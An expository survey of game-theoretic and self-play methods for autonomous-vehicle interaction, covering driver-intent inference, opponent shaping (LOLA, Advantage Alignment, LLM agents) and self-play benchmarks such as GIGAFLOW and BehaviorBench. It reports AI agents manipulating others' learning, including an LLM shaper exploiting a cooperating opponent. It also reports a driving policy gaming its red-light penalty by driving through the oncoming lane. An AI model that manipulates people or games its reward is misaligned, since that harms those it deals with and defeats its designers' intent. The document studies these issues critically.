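| An obstacle that keeps its lane | 1.000 |
| A player in a game, always egoistic | 0.947 |
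| A player with the best single angle for that merge | 0.821 |
| A player whose angle is re-estimated throughout | 0.753 |

The paper's widely advertised 25% gain is a reduction in squared error, which corresponds to about 13% in distance. Most of the gain came from the angle, since treating the driver as a selfish player gave only a 5% improvement. The recordings are of human drivers merging among other human drivers, so they can't show whether drivers treat an AV the same way.

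### When the goal changes, or the driver bluffs

In one recorded merge, the driver behind the gap looked egoistic after two seconds and refused to make room. At five seconds the driver dropped back, and the estimated angle became more prosocial. After the other car merged, the driver closed the distance to it and the estimate returned to egoistic.

I doubt

 that the driver's values changed twice in a few seconds. More likely, the driver saw that the other car was coming over anyway. The fitted angle absorbs whatever the reward function leaves out, including fear of a collision. Merging drivers in the recordings were also more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of, which suggests that the angle depends on the situation as well as the person. For prediction this hardly matters. For planning it does, because an AV may count on generosity from a driver who was only giving way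 to pressure.

An estimate follows such a change faster if the model allows for one. Suppose the driver in the example eases off ten times in a row and then turns selfish. An AV that treats the angle as fixed will have reached odds of about 57,000 to 1 in favour of "prosocial", and will need nine contrary observations to reverse them. If its model includes a 5% chance of a switch at every step, it needs only two, but a stray tap on the brakes also sways its estimate more. *Interaction-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Heiker, Quan and Falcone, 2026) allows for switching by treating the decisions of all the nearby drivers as a hidden state that moves from one configuration to another.

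Another difficulty is that drivers show whether they will make room only when there is someone to make room for. In a simulated merge, Schwarting and colleagues gave the other car a true angle of 80°. The AV's estimate was poor until the cars began to interact near the end of the lane. It converged quickly during the interaction, then drifted away from the true value afterwards.

Bluffing is harder to handle because inverse RL assumes that drivers act to reach their goals directly, while a bluffer acts to change the AV's estimate of those goals. A driver who has noticed that AVs yield to aggressive drivers can speed up for a second, be classified as egoistic, and keep the gap. Pretending to be selfish has almost no downside for the driver, and it works better the more the AV relies on its estimate. Pretending to be generous and then closing the gap is more dangerous, but it rarely benefits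 the bluffer, who would also be in the crash, unless they are staging a collision for insurance money. An AV could model drivers who reason about its inferences, but it would then have to estimate how many steps ahead each driver thinks as well as what they want.

An AV can also learn a driver's intentions by acting and observing the response. *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions* (2023) adds a reward for information to the planner, so that the car favours movements that make other drivers' intentions clearer. The paper compares this planner with one that predicts traffic using neural networks and with a version without the information reward. The tests were lane changes in CARLA, a driving simulator, with one, two or six cars in the target lane. Those cars followed a standard car-following rule, so they could not bluff or react angrily. Edging towards a gap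 to see what happens also puts pressure on the driver behind it, so the AV influences that driver as well as observing them.

### Planning on a reaction

A planner that treats other cars as moving obstacles will wait at the end of a ramp until a gap appears. A planner that counts on reactions looks for the action $u_R$ that is best once the human has responded:

$$\max_{u_R}\ R_R\big(u_R,\ u_H^*(u_R)\big), \qquad u_H^*(u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(u_R, u_H)$$

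$R_R$ and $R_H$ are the robot's and the human's rewards, and $u_H^*$ is the human's best response to the robot's actions. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) uses this response to plan the car's actions. The car can merge into a gap that is initially too small because it expects the driver behind to brake.

In the chicken game, this planner always goes, because the human's best reply to a car that is already moving over is to yield, which gives the AV its payoff of 1. But the human yields only if they notice the car. By the threshold from the previous section, the AV should wait if more than 0.5% of drivers are looking at their phones and fail to react.

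Game theorists call this arrangement a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves and a follower responds. Schwarting and colleagues chose not to use it because it is often unclear who leads in traffic. In their version, each side keeps adjusting to the other until neither has reason to change, so the AV can't assume the role of leader. They also class the 2016 method among those that assume all drivers are selfish in the same way.

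All this influence ends with the encounter and leaves the driver's policy as it was.

### LOLA and the other agent's next lesson

Opponent shaping aims at what the other agent will learn. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the idea to deep RL with a method called LOLA. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters of two agents' policies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected rewards. An ordinary or "naive" learner moves its parameters in the direction that raises its own reward, as if the other agent stood still. A LOLA agent instead maximises the reward it would get after the other has taken one naive learning step, $\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$. For a small step, its update is

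$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\, \nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \delta\eta\, \big(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1\big)^{T}\, \nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$$

- $\delta\, \nabla_{\theta_1} V_1$ is the naive update, with step size $\delta$.
- $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$ is how much agent 1 gains or loses as agent 2's policy changes.
- $\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$ is how a change in agent 1's policy alters the direction in which agent 2 learns.
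- $\eta$ is the assumed size of agent 2's learning step.

The product in the last term therefore moves agent 1 towards behaviour that will teach agent 2 something useful to agent 1.

In the chicken game, the AV goes with probability $q$ and the human with probability $p$, so their expected payoffs are $q(1-200p)$ and $p(1-50q)$. The naive part of the AV's update is $1 - 200p$. The AV loses $200q$ per unit of $p$, and each unit of $q$ lowers the human's incentive to go by 50, so the shaping part is $\eta \times (-200q) \times (-50) = 10{,}000\,\eta q$. If both sides go 1% of the time, the naive part is $-1$ and the AV backs off, as in the previous section. With $\eta = 0.02$, the shaping part adds 2, which raises the total to 1, so the AV goes more often. This lowers its payoff now but is expected to teach the human to yield.

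If the human is also a LOLA learner, the human's update is $0.5 + 2 = 2.5$, so both sides go more often. If they reach the point where both always go, every encounter is a crash. The AV's update is then $1 - 200 + 200 = 1$ and the human's is $1 - 50 + 200 = 151$. Neither backs down, because each relies on the other to give way after the next update.

Later research found the same weakness more generally. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes LOLA's failures to agents "accelerating forwards" because they assume the opponent will respond. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour arrogant, because a LOLA agent assumes its opponent is naive and ignores the possibility of being shaped itself. The assumed learning rate $\eta$ may also differ from the opponent's actual rate, as *COLA* notes, and the actual rate is unknown for a commuter.

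LOLA solved the problem it was built for, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Over 50 training runs, Foerster and colleagues found that naive learners mostly ended up defecting, while pairs of LOLA agents learned something close to tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. The basic method needs the other agent's parameters, though a variant estimates them from behaviour.

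### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, get rid of the imagined learning step. They assume that each agent tries to maximise its own reward and that the opponent picks actions in proportion to the exponential of their expected reward, which is the same kind of rule that Schwarting and colleagues use to infer goals. The shaping then needs only advantages. An action's advantage, $A$, is how much better it turns out than the agent's average from that state. Agent 1 trains in the ordinary way, but replaces its own advantage at time $t$ with

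$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma \Big(\sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k\Big) A^2_t$$

The sum in brackets measures how well things have gone for agent 1 lately, $A^2_t$ measures how good the current action is for agent 2, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the shaping. Agent 1 becomes more likely to help agent 2 if things have gone well for agent 1, and more likely to hurt agent 2 if they have gone badly.

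Suppose giving way has an advantage of $-0.5$ for the AV and $1$ for the other driver, and $\beta\gamma = 0.5$. After a good run, when the sum is 2, the adjusted advantage is $-0.5 + 0.5 \times 2 \times 1 = 0.5$, so training makes giving way more likely. After a bad run, when the sum is $-2$, the adjusted advantage is $-1.5$.

This requires one multiplication, whereas LOLA requires second derivatives, and computing them takes work that grows with the square of the number of parameters. Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's update has a similar form, under a technical condition on the policies. They also prove that the extra term is zero at an equilibrium. That removes one source of LOLA's instability, but it also means that an AV and a driver who have settled on "human goes, AV yields" will keep doing that.

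*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) simulates companies and investors facing climate risk. With more than two agents, its formula adds up the other agents' advantages, using the same bracketed sum for all of them. Taken literally, the formula would make an AV that one driver has just cut off less generous to everyone nearby, unless its policy had learned to tell them apart.

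A more direct way to change another agent's incentives is to pay it. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), Yang, Li and colleagues let agents give each other rewards, and each agent learns what to give by predicting how the reward will change the recipient's learning. In the SVO example, opening the gap leaves the driver worse off by 1 and the AV better off by 3, so any payment between 1 and 3 would benefit both. Cars cannot pay each other at a merge today. If they could, drivers who now make room for free might learn to refuse unless they are paid.

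### Shaping language-model agents

Drivers don't share their parameters or advantages, so the tests most relevant to roads are those where the shaper sees only the other agent's actions. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) set this up as a series of trials in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. In each trial, the two agents play several episodes, and the co-player learns after each one. The shaper updates only at the end of the trial, to maximise its total reward, so it benefits from what the co-player learned along the way. It needs memory of the current episode to reciprocate, and memory across episodes to track how the co-player is changing.

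Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted this to language models. They used two copies of Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, a small model even when it came out. Each trial had five parallel games of five episodes, with 20 rounds per episode. The opponent saw the last round's moves and learned after every episode. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes. As a baseline, two ordinary learners played each other. These are the average payoffs per round after training:

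| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies (zero-sum) | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper rewarded most for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the stag hunt, both players do best when they both choose the riskier option, but 90% of the baseline runs settled on the safe one. The shaper led every run to the better outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, it kept its opponent cooperating while it increasingly defected. Changing the shaper's reward, without changing the opponent's payoffs, turned that exploitation into cooperation.

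The Chicken result is the most relevant to merging. In each baseline run, one player ended up swerving and the other going straight, but which player swerved varied from run to run. The shaper began swerving much less often early in training, and the opponent learned to swerve every time. Because this was a matrix game, any collisions during training only lowered the players' scores.

Garcia Segura and colleagues checked that the extra information alone did not produce these effects and that shaping worked on opponents with different starting habits. However, they trained a new shaper for each kind of opponent and tested it on the opponent it had trained with, whereas an AV would have to shape drivers it had never met.

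In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open language models with ordinary RL in a disguised prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items. The models became greedy in all three games. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with each other and punished greedy players. When the researchers froze one of these agents and trained a naive learner against it, the learner failed to exploit it and moved towards cooperation. A released AV policy is similarly fixed while the people around it keep learning. But the frozen agent could see its partner's last move and respond in the next round, and its training used the other agents' advantages, which developers cannot obtain from human drivers.

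### Active Markov games at intersections

An ordinary Markov game does not model how agents' policies change as they learn. *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduces the active Markov game, which adds the agents' policy parameters and the rules by which they update them. In this model, agent $i$'s action affects both the next state and the experience from which the other agents learn, so agent $i$ can plan for both effects.

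In *Beyond Rule-Based Agents*, Gui, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to driving by training an AV together with a varied pool of opponents, all adapting to one another. They tested it in CARLA at intersections without traffic lights and in rare, difficult situations. The paper reports a 98% success rate, a 2% collision rate, and clearly better performance than the standard RL algorithms PPO, DDPG and IPPO (in which every agent runs PPO independently).

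The framework may have contributed less to the results than the training pool did. *Supplementary Material for the Active Markov Game Framework* (2026) models the next state as depending on the state, the actions and the policies: $s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, \pi_t)$. Two policies that choose the same action can then lead to different outcomes, which isn't how a car's physics work. The supplement also describes the policies as part of a larger state, which helps the learner keep track of whom it is facing. But PPO, DDPG and IPPO don't model how others learn, so outperforming them doesn't show how much of the gain comes from modelling adaptation and how much from meeting more kinds of opponent.

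The supplement also reports that training was slow and unstable with a single reward at the end, and much better with frequent intermediate rewards. Khan and colleagues warn that such reward design makes it hard to tell whether the agents solved a social dilemma or the rewards removed it. The opponents adapted during training, so the 98% is mainly evidence about how the AV handles varied drivers, and offers little evidence about whether it can influence drivers who keep learning after its release. A collision in one run out of 50 would also be intolerable on a real road, although the scenarios were chosen to be hard.

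### What carries over to roads

Shaping takes many encounters. If each of the 200–300 training epochs in Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiments was one trial, the players met 100,000 to 150,000 times. A commuter who passes the same ramp twice each working day would need 200 to 300 years to have that many encounters. A developer could do most of the training in simulation, but only if the simulated drivers learn as people do. People probably also learn from far fewer encounters than a small language model does, like the players who changed their behavior after Cooper and colleagues' punishing car blocked them once.

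A single car mostly meets strangers, but a fleet running one policy can influence what a driver learns over many encounters. The strength of that influence depends on whether drivers can recognise the fleet's cars. Suppose the fleet makes up 2% of the traffic a driver meets. If its cars look like any others, a change in their behaviour has only a fiftieth of the effect on the driver's learning that it had in the chicken example, and the shaping term falls from $10{,}000\,\eta q$ to $200\,\eta q$. If visible roof sensors identify the cars, the driver can form a separate habit for them, and the full effect returns.

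A fleet can't play tit-for-tat with individual drivers unless it recognises them, as Cooper and colleagues' car would have to. Otherwise, it can only change the habits of drivers in general. A car that refuses to yield also takes the risk now, while other cars in the fleet benefit later from more cautious drivers. A policy trained to do well on each trip separately isn't rewarded for that later benefit.

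The developer of a self-driving car might shape how other drivers learn, even without meaning to. In the experiments, the shaper updated once for every five updates by its opponent, and it optimised its total reward over all five. A company that releases a new version every few months and keeps the versions with the best average trip times is also selecting over a period in which drivers have been learning. With only a few releases a year, that selection would be weak and slow, but it would still favour a version that taught people to get out of the car's way.

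Khan and colleagues define shaping as acting "to manipulate the co-player's learning dynamics", which doesn't distinguish between good and bad uses. An indicator light also influences other drivers, but it does so by giving them accurate information. An AV that swerves towards a gap it does not plan to enter, to see which drivers react, relies on a false impression, and most people would call that manipulation even if it saved everyone time.

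Where there is no deception, a useful test is whether the other party ends up better or worse off than without the shaping. By that measure, the stag-hunt shaper was a good influence, since its opponent's payoff rose from 1.30 to 3.96, while the prisoner's-dilemma shaper was a bad one. In chicken, the opponent got the worse of two equilibria every time instead of about half the time. The shaper's own payoff rose in all three games, so a developer that measures only its own cars' trip times and collisions could not distinguish good influence from bad. It would also have to measure delay and hard braking among the drivers behind its cars, before and after each release.

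## Experiments on policies trained against copies of themselves

A driving policy has to meet a great many other drivers in training, and someone has to supply them. Recordings of real traffic don't respond to the policy, and hand-written rules respond in only one way. Self-play instead fills the simulated road with copies of the policy. A round of training has five steps:

1. The simulator places some dozens of vehicles on a map and gives each one a destination.
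2. The same network controls every vehicle. Each copy receives the road and the nearby vehicles as they appear from its own position, but not the others' destinations.
3. All the vehicles drive at once, and the simulator records what each one observed, did and earned.
4. The training algorithm pools these records and makes the actions that earned more than expected more likely. Nearly all the studies below use PPO, which keeps each change to the policy small.
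5. The updated network goes into every vehicle, and the next round begins.

At first the vehicles drive almost at random and crash. As the policy improves, so does the traffic around it, because the other vehicles run copies of the same policy. *TerraZero* (2026), which presents a self-play system for driving, describes this as an automatic curriculum, since nobody has to design the harder scenarios by hand.

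*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that most of self-play's successes came in variants of zero-sum games, and driving probably isn't one. At a merge, two copies of a policy only need to share a rule for who goes first. If every car let the longer vehicle through, nobody would crash, and training would do little to replace that rule with the one in the highway code.

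### GIGAFLOW

The best-known experiment of this kind used GIGAFLOW, a simulator and training system from Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) ran 38,400 simulated worlds in parallel on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each. In just under ten days the policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, without any human driving data. The run cost less than $8,000, based on the paper's figure of under $5 per million kilometres.

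The reward has more parts than the simple +1, −1 and 0 of Cornelisse and colleagues. These are the main ones:

| Reward term | What the agent gains or loses | Range of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | +1 for reaching a waypoint or destination | fixed |
| Collision | −(weight + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −weight | 0 to 3 |
| Red light | −weight for crossing the stop line | 0 to 1 |
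| Discomfort | −weight for each limit on acceleration or jerk exceeded | 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane direction | small reward for following the lane, penalty for driving against it | 0.00025 to 0.025 |
| Reversing | −weight per second | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Forward movement | up to 0.0025 per second | fixed |

The simulator draws new weights for each agent at the start of every episode. An agent receives its own weights as an input but can't observe anyone else's. One network therefore learns a range of driving styles, from avoiding every risk to, for a few agents, being willing to drive against traffic. Each copy has to cope with neighbours whose style it doesn't know.

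These weights also determine how long an agent would wait to avoid a crash. Future rewards shrink by 0.1% every 0.3 seconds, so an agent about to reach its last goal loses roughly 0.0033 in reward by waiting one second. The penalty for a collision at 10 m/s is 4 for the most careful drivers and 1 for the least careful, which at that rate equals waiting about 20 minutes or 5 minutes (ignoring any later goals that the crash puts out of reach). Soni and Fox would expect pedestrians in real traffic to treat a crash as equivalent to waiting something like millions of seconds, far longer than even GIGAFLOW's careful drivers would wait.

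Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also made up to 5% of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10% brake sharply at random moments. They left these agents' own data out of the training, so the policy learned to cope with such drivers without learning to drive like them.

They then tested a single trained policy on three benchmarks against the best earlier results:

| Benchmark | What controls the other cars | GIGAFLOW | Best earlier result |
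|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (Longest6 routes) | hand-written rules and staged events | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan | a car-following rule, along lane centres | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | a car-following rule, along recorded paths | 99.2 | 94.3 |

It is impressive that one policy beat all the earlier systems, since each of them was trained or designed for a single benchmark. In the recorded scenarios, human recordings supplied the starting positions and, in Waymax, the paths, but the other cars' speeds came from the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule that accelerates a car towards a target speed and slows it as the gap to the car in front shrinks. The abstract by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues is therefore too generous in describing these scenarios as driving "amidst human drivers". GIGAFLOW's eight training maps were altered versions of CARLA's own, so the CARLA result involves new situations more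 than new roads.

The team reviewed the 187 collisions that remained in 44,097 Waymax scenarios and judged that the policy could have avoided five of them. In most of the others, a test car swerved into the policy's car or the scenario began with a collision. The team was judging its own policy, but the review suggests that the benchmark traffic had become a poor way to find the policy's faults.

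In a further test, all 50 vehicles in each world were copies of the policy set to drive cautiously, with the random disturbances to their movement removed. The policy drove an average of 3 million kilometres between incidents, while American drivers have one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres. The policy's figure measures how well cautious copies drive among one another.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues stress that all of their work took place in simulation. Their policy received other vehicles' positions as lists of numbers. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) has since trained policies by self-play on camera-like images. It replaces reinforcement learning with a form of imitation in which the learner drives and an expert policy provides the action the learner should have taken.

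### BehaviorBench

Testing whether a self-play policy can drive among unfamiliar drivers requires a variety of such drivers. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) built BehaviorBench for this purpose in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*. They argue that the usual benchmarks are too easy, because a planner that follows its lane and checks for collisions already scores close to the top on nuPlan.

The scenes come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic. Each scene gets a score for how much interaction it demands. The number of vehicles whose paths cross the test car's path makes up 30% of the score, and time spent within three seconds of a collision makes up 20%. Braking and steering near others count for 15% each, and crowding and distance to the goal for 10% each. The score is halved if the car can reach its goal without turning or changing lanes. The 1,000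 highest-scoring scenes form the interactive set, and another 1,000 drawn at random serve for comparison.

In each scene the planner under test drives one car, and one of eight kinds of traffic surrounds it:

- cars that follow the IDM rule
- copies of a plain self-play policy, trained with PPO on a simple reward
- SMART, a model trained to imitate human driving
- replayed recordings, which don't react to anything
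- Aggressive, Normal and Cautious drivers, all from one self-play network with GIGAFLOW-style reward weights set to three different styles
- a mixture of those three styles.

The score for a scene is

$$\text{Score} = (1-F)(1-O)\,G\,\big(0.2\,S_{\text{comfort}} + 0.5\,S_{\text{alignment}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{centring}}\big)$$

where $F$ is 1 if the car caused a collision, $O$ is 1 if it left the road, and $G$ is 1 if it reached its goal. A failure on any of the three makes the whole score zero. The terms in the last bracket run from 0 to 1 and measure smoothness, keeping to the direction of the lane and keeping to its centre.

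A low score can therefore mean that a policy drives dangerously, slowly or just clumsily. When driving among copies of itself, the self-play policy reached its goal in 97% of the interactive scenes but scored only about 60 out of 100, because it drove jerkily and wandered from the lane centre. The table gives the score and at-fault collision rate for three planners. PDM is a rule-based planner that won the nuPlan competition in 2023, and the hybrid combines PDM with the self-play policy.

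| Other traffic (interactive scenes) | PDM: score | Self-play: score | Hybrid: score | PDM: at-fault collisions | Self-play: at-fault collisions | Hybrid: at-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 29.2 | 59.5 | 74.0 | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| IDM | 24.1 | 45.1 | 57.1 | 1.7% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| SMART | 30.4 | 47.2 | 62.9 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| Aggressive | 20.8 | 46.5 | 53.2 | 3.4% | 3.6% | 1.9% |
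| Normal | 14.0 | 42.6 | 47.0 | 4.4% | 5.0% | 2.8% |
| Cautious | 8.4 | 40.1 | 39.1 | 6.9% | 5.1% | 3.6% |
| Mixture of styles | 12.7 | 42.6 | 44.9 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| Replayed recordings | 20.7 | 37.1 | 52.4 | 3.1% | 21.2% | 11.5% |

(The scores for the self-play and hybrid planners are averages over three training runs. The collision rates appear to come from one run.)

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies overfit to their training partners, meaning they do well with agents from training and badly with unfamiliar ones. The table appears at first to support this. The self-play policy caused collisions in 0.5% of scenes among copies of itself, in 3.6–5.1% among other reactive traffic, and in 21.2% among replayed recordings.

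However, copies of the self-play policy might be easy traffic for any policy. PDM is a useful comparison because it follows rules and has no training partners to overfit to. It also had its fewest at-fault collisions among those copies. When IDM traffic replaced the copies, the self-play policy's at-fault collision rate rose eightfold and PDM's rose less than twofold. When SMART traffic replaced them, the self-play policy's rate rose ninefold and PDM's hardly changed. Overfitting explains these two increases better than easy traffic does. But when Cautious traffic replaced the copies, the self-play policy's rate rose tenfold and PDM's nearly eightfold, so most of that increase probably has nothing to do with training partners.

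PDM has low collision rates, but it also makes little progress, which gives it fewer chances to collide. It can't change lanes, and among replayed cars it reached its goal in only 21% of the interactive scenes, compared with 64% for the self-play policy.

Distelzweig and colleagues trained their policies for 100 billion steps and tested them along the way, but more training did not steadily reduce collisions in IDM traffic. These stayed about ten times as frequent as collisions among copies, which remained near zero throughout. The gap was even wider with a richer reward that included terms for comfort and lane-keeping.

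They regard GIGAFLOW's randomised weights as a highly effective remedy, though one that takes a lot of compute. Their own data support this less strongly. A network they trained with randomised weights caused collisions in 3.7% of the interactive scenes when it drove the test car in its Normal style among IDM traffic, compared with 4.0% for the plain policy. They did not test GIGAFLOW itself, which is closed-source, and their network was about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and had a tenth of the training steps. The result therefore doesn't show that GIGAFLOW's method fails, but it suggests that random weights alone are not enough.

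### The hybrid planner

The hybrid planner uses rules where they suffice and the learned policy where they don't. At each step it works as follows:

1. PDM assumes that every other vehicle will hold its speed and direction for the next four seconds. It generates 15 candidate paths along the lane at different speeds and scores each one.
2. If any path scores above zero, the car follows the best.
3. If all of them score zero, the planner takes the self-play policy's eight most likely actions, simulates each for one second under the same assumption about the other vehicles, and picks the best.

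The hybrid got the highest score in seven of the eight kinds of traffic and caused fewer collisions than the self-play policy in all eight. Its score benefited somewhat because its third step ranks the candidate actions by the benchmark's own scoring formula.

The hybrid did not help among Cautious drivers, where it scored 39.1 against the plain self-play policy's 40.1, a difference well within the variation between training runs. It caused fewer collisions but left the road more often, and it reached its goal in 60% of scenes, compared with 70% for the plain policy. In the example scenes, one Cautious car waited at a junction for the whole scene and another reversed to make room. A planner that predicts such cars will keep doing what they are doing can wait behind them indefinitely. On the standard nuPlan benchmark, where PDM was already strong, the hybrid gained almost nothing (92.5 against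 92.1).

The hybrid planner performed worse in interactive scenes when it looked further ahead. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that nobody reacts to the car, which makes the planner too cautious when applied over a longer horizon. The same assumption keeps a planner waiting at the end of a ramp.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues kept their simple reward and dealt with alien conventions by pulling the policy towards human habits. They first trained a small network, the anchor, to predict what a human driver would do next, using as little as 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then froze the anchor and trained a new policy by self-play, minimising

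$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o)\big) \Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary RL objective. In the second, $\tau$ is the anchor, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $o$ is what the car observes, and $\lambda$ sets how hard the anchor pulls. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

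$$D_{\text{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a \tau(a \mid o)\, \ln \frac{\tau(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}$$

Suppose that in some situation the anchor brakes with probability 0.9 and keeps going with probability 0.1. The penalty is zero for a policy with the same probabilities, $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$ for one that brakes half the time, and 1.76 for one that brakes only 10% of the time. The policy can still depart from human habits, but only where the reward for doing so exceeds the penalty. Training applies the penalty in the situations the policy itself gets into, including many that never occur in the recordings.

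For the main test, Cornelisse and colleagues put each policy into 10,000 scenes it had not seen, among replayed human traffic:

| Human driving used for the anchor | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal cleanly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain self-play) | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
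| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Anchoring the policy to half an hour of human driving cut its at-fault collisions by two thirds. A version of SMART that learned from 52 days of human driving still caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. But the anchored policy finished only 96.8% of scenes cleanly, compared with 96.7% for the plain policy, because it left the road more than twice as often. The trade is still a good one if the avoided collisions were the dangerous ones, and the paper's severity figures suggest they were. The change in speed at impact exceeded 15 mph in 23.3% of the plain policy's collisions and 2.0% of the anchored policy's.

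Some of the improvement probably comes from slowing down. Plain self-play policies finished their scenes in 3.8 seconds on average, while anchored policies took 6.4 seconds. A self-play policy rushes to its goal because later rewards count for less, whereas people are content to arrive on time.

The 30-minute figure covers only the anchor's training. The maps, starting positions and destinations for self-play also came from Waymo's recordings. This kind of data takes far fewer resources to collect than good examples of driving, but it still requires some.

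A more serious limitation is that the replayed human drivers do not react to the policy's car. This can make the policy look worse than it is, since a real driver might have braked for the car, or better than it is, since a replayed driver never closes a gap to stop the car from merging or learns that it gives way. A good result in replayed traffic shows that the policy can drive among people who behave as they did when another driver was in its place.

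Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies directly against replayed traffic. These policies caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of scenes with replayed cars, the lowest rate of all, but in 0.8–1.2% of scenes with copies of themselves. They had overfitted to cars that never respond, and a developer who looked only at the replay results would have been misled into choosing them.

Absolute collision rates also vary a great deal between studies, so comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between them. Plain self-play caused collisions in 9.5% of BehaviorBench's randomly chosen replay scenes but 2.1% in Cornelisse and colleagues' study, although both teams used the same simulator and dataset. Different rules for assigning fault can't explain all of the difference, because Cornelisse and colleagues counted only 2.7% even when they included every collision. On the 200 hardest scenes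 they could find, the anchored policies' rate rose to 2.1–2.8%.

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) had earlier anchored self-play to a much larger model of human driving, trained on a large body of recorded traffic. It adds a reward at every step for actions to which that model assigns high probability. It also adds a KL penalty in the order KL(policy ‖ human model) rather than the reverse, which punishes the policy more for doing things that people almost never do. If people swerve in 0.1% of cases and the policy in 20%, the penalty is 0.88 in this order and 0.22 in the other.

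Chang and colleagues wanted realistic traffic for testing other planners. Their policy scored 0.741 on Waymo's measure of realism, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.766 for the best imitation model. It ran about ten times as fast as the imitation models. The policy network has only about 65,000 parameters, so the large model is needed only in training.

### Which traffic rules emerge

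Realism scores barely measure whether a policy gives way to the right car. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) examined this directly in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained policies by self-play on a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to deploy one, using GIGAFLOW-style random weights and no human driving data. They then staged situations on the map and watched what their better policy did.

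The policy learned to turn from the correct lane, failing in one of 128 trials. The reward has no term for lane choice, but a car in the wrong lane has to cut across other cars. The policy did not learn which car has priority. In 63 trials, a car on a main road and a car on a side road approached the same junction or roundabout on course to collide. None collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of trials. When Sisask and colleagues hid the give-way lines from the cars, the outcome changed in one trial.

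The copies had evidently found some other way to settle who goes first, and it worked every time among themselves. But a human driver on the main road would expect the side-road car to wait, and it often wouldn't. Cornelisse and colleagues warn about this kind of alien convention, which can't be detected by counting collisions among copies.

The policy responded inconsistently to pedestrians. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crossing. When pedestrians were already crossing, it stopped in 14% of trials, steered behind them in 71% and drove in front of them in 15%. The reward contained nothing specific to pedestrians.

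The policy also exploited a gap in the red-light penalty. The simulator applied the penalty when a car crossed a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars drove around it through the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues attribute about 16% of the red-light violations they reviewed to this behavior. Most of the rest came from a mismatch between their definition of a violation and CARLA's. They plan to add a penalty for driving through the junction itself while the light is red. Failing to give way is harder to fix, because they have not found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded.

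The random weights produced drivers of different kinds, with collision weights ranging from 0 to 1. Pairs in which at least one driver had a weight below 0.1 were about 19% of all pairs but accounted for 49% of collisions. The other driver's weight made little difference. A policy trained to be very careful can therefore still have many collisions if the drivers around it have weak incentives to avoid them.

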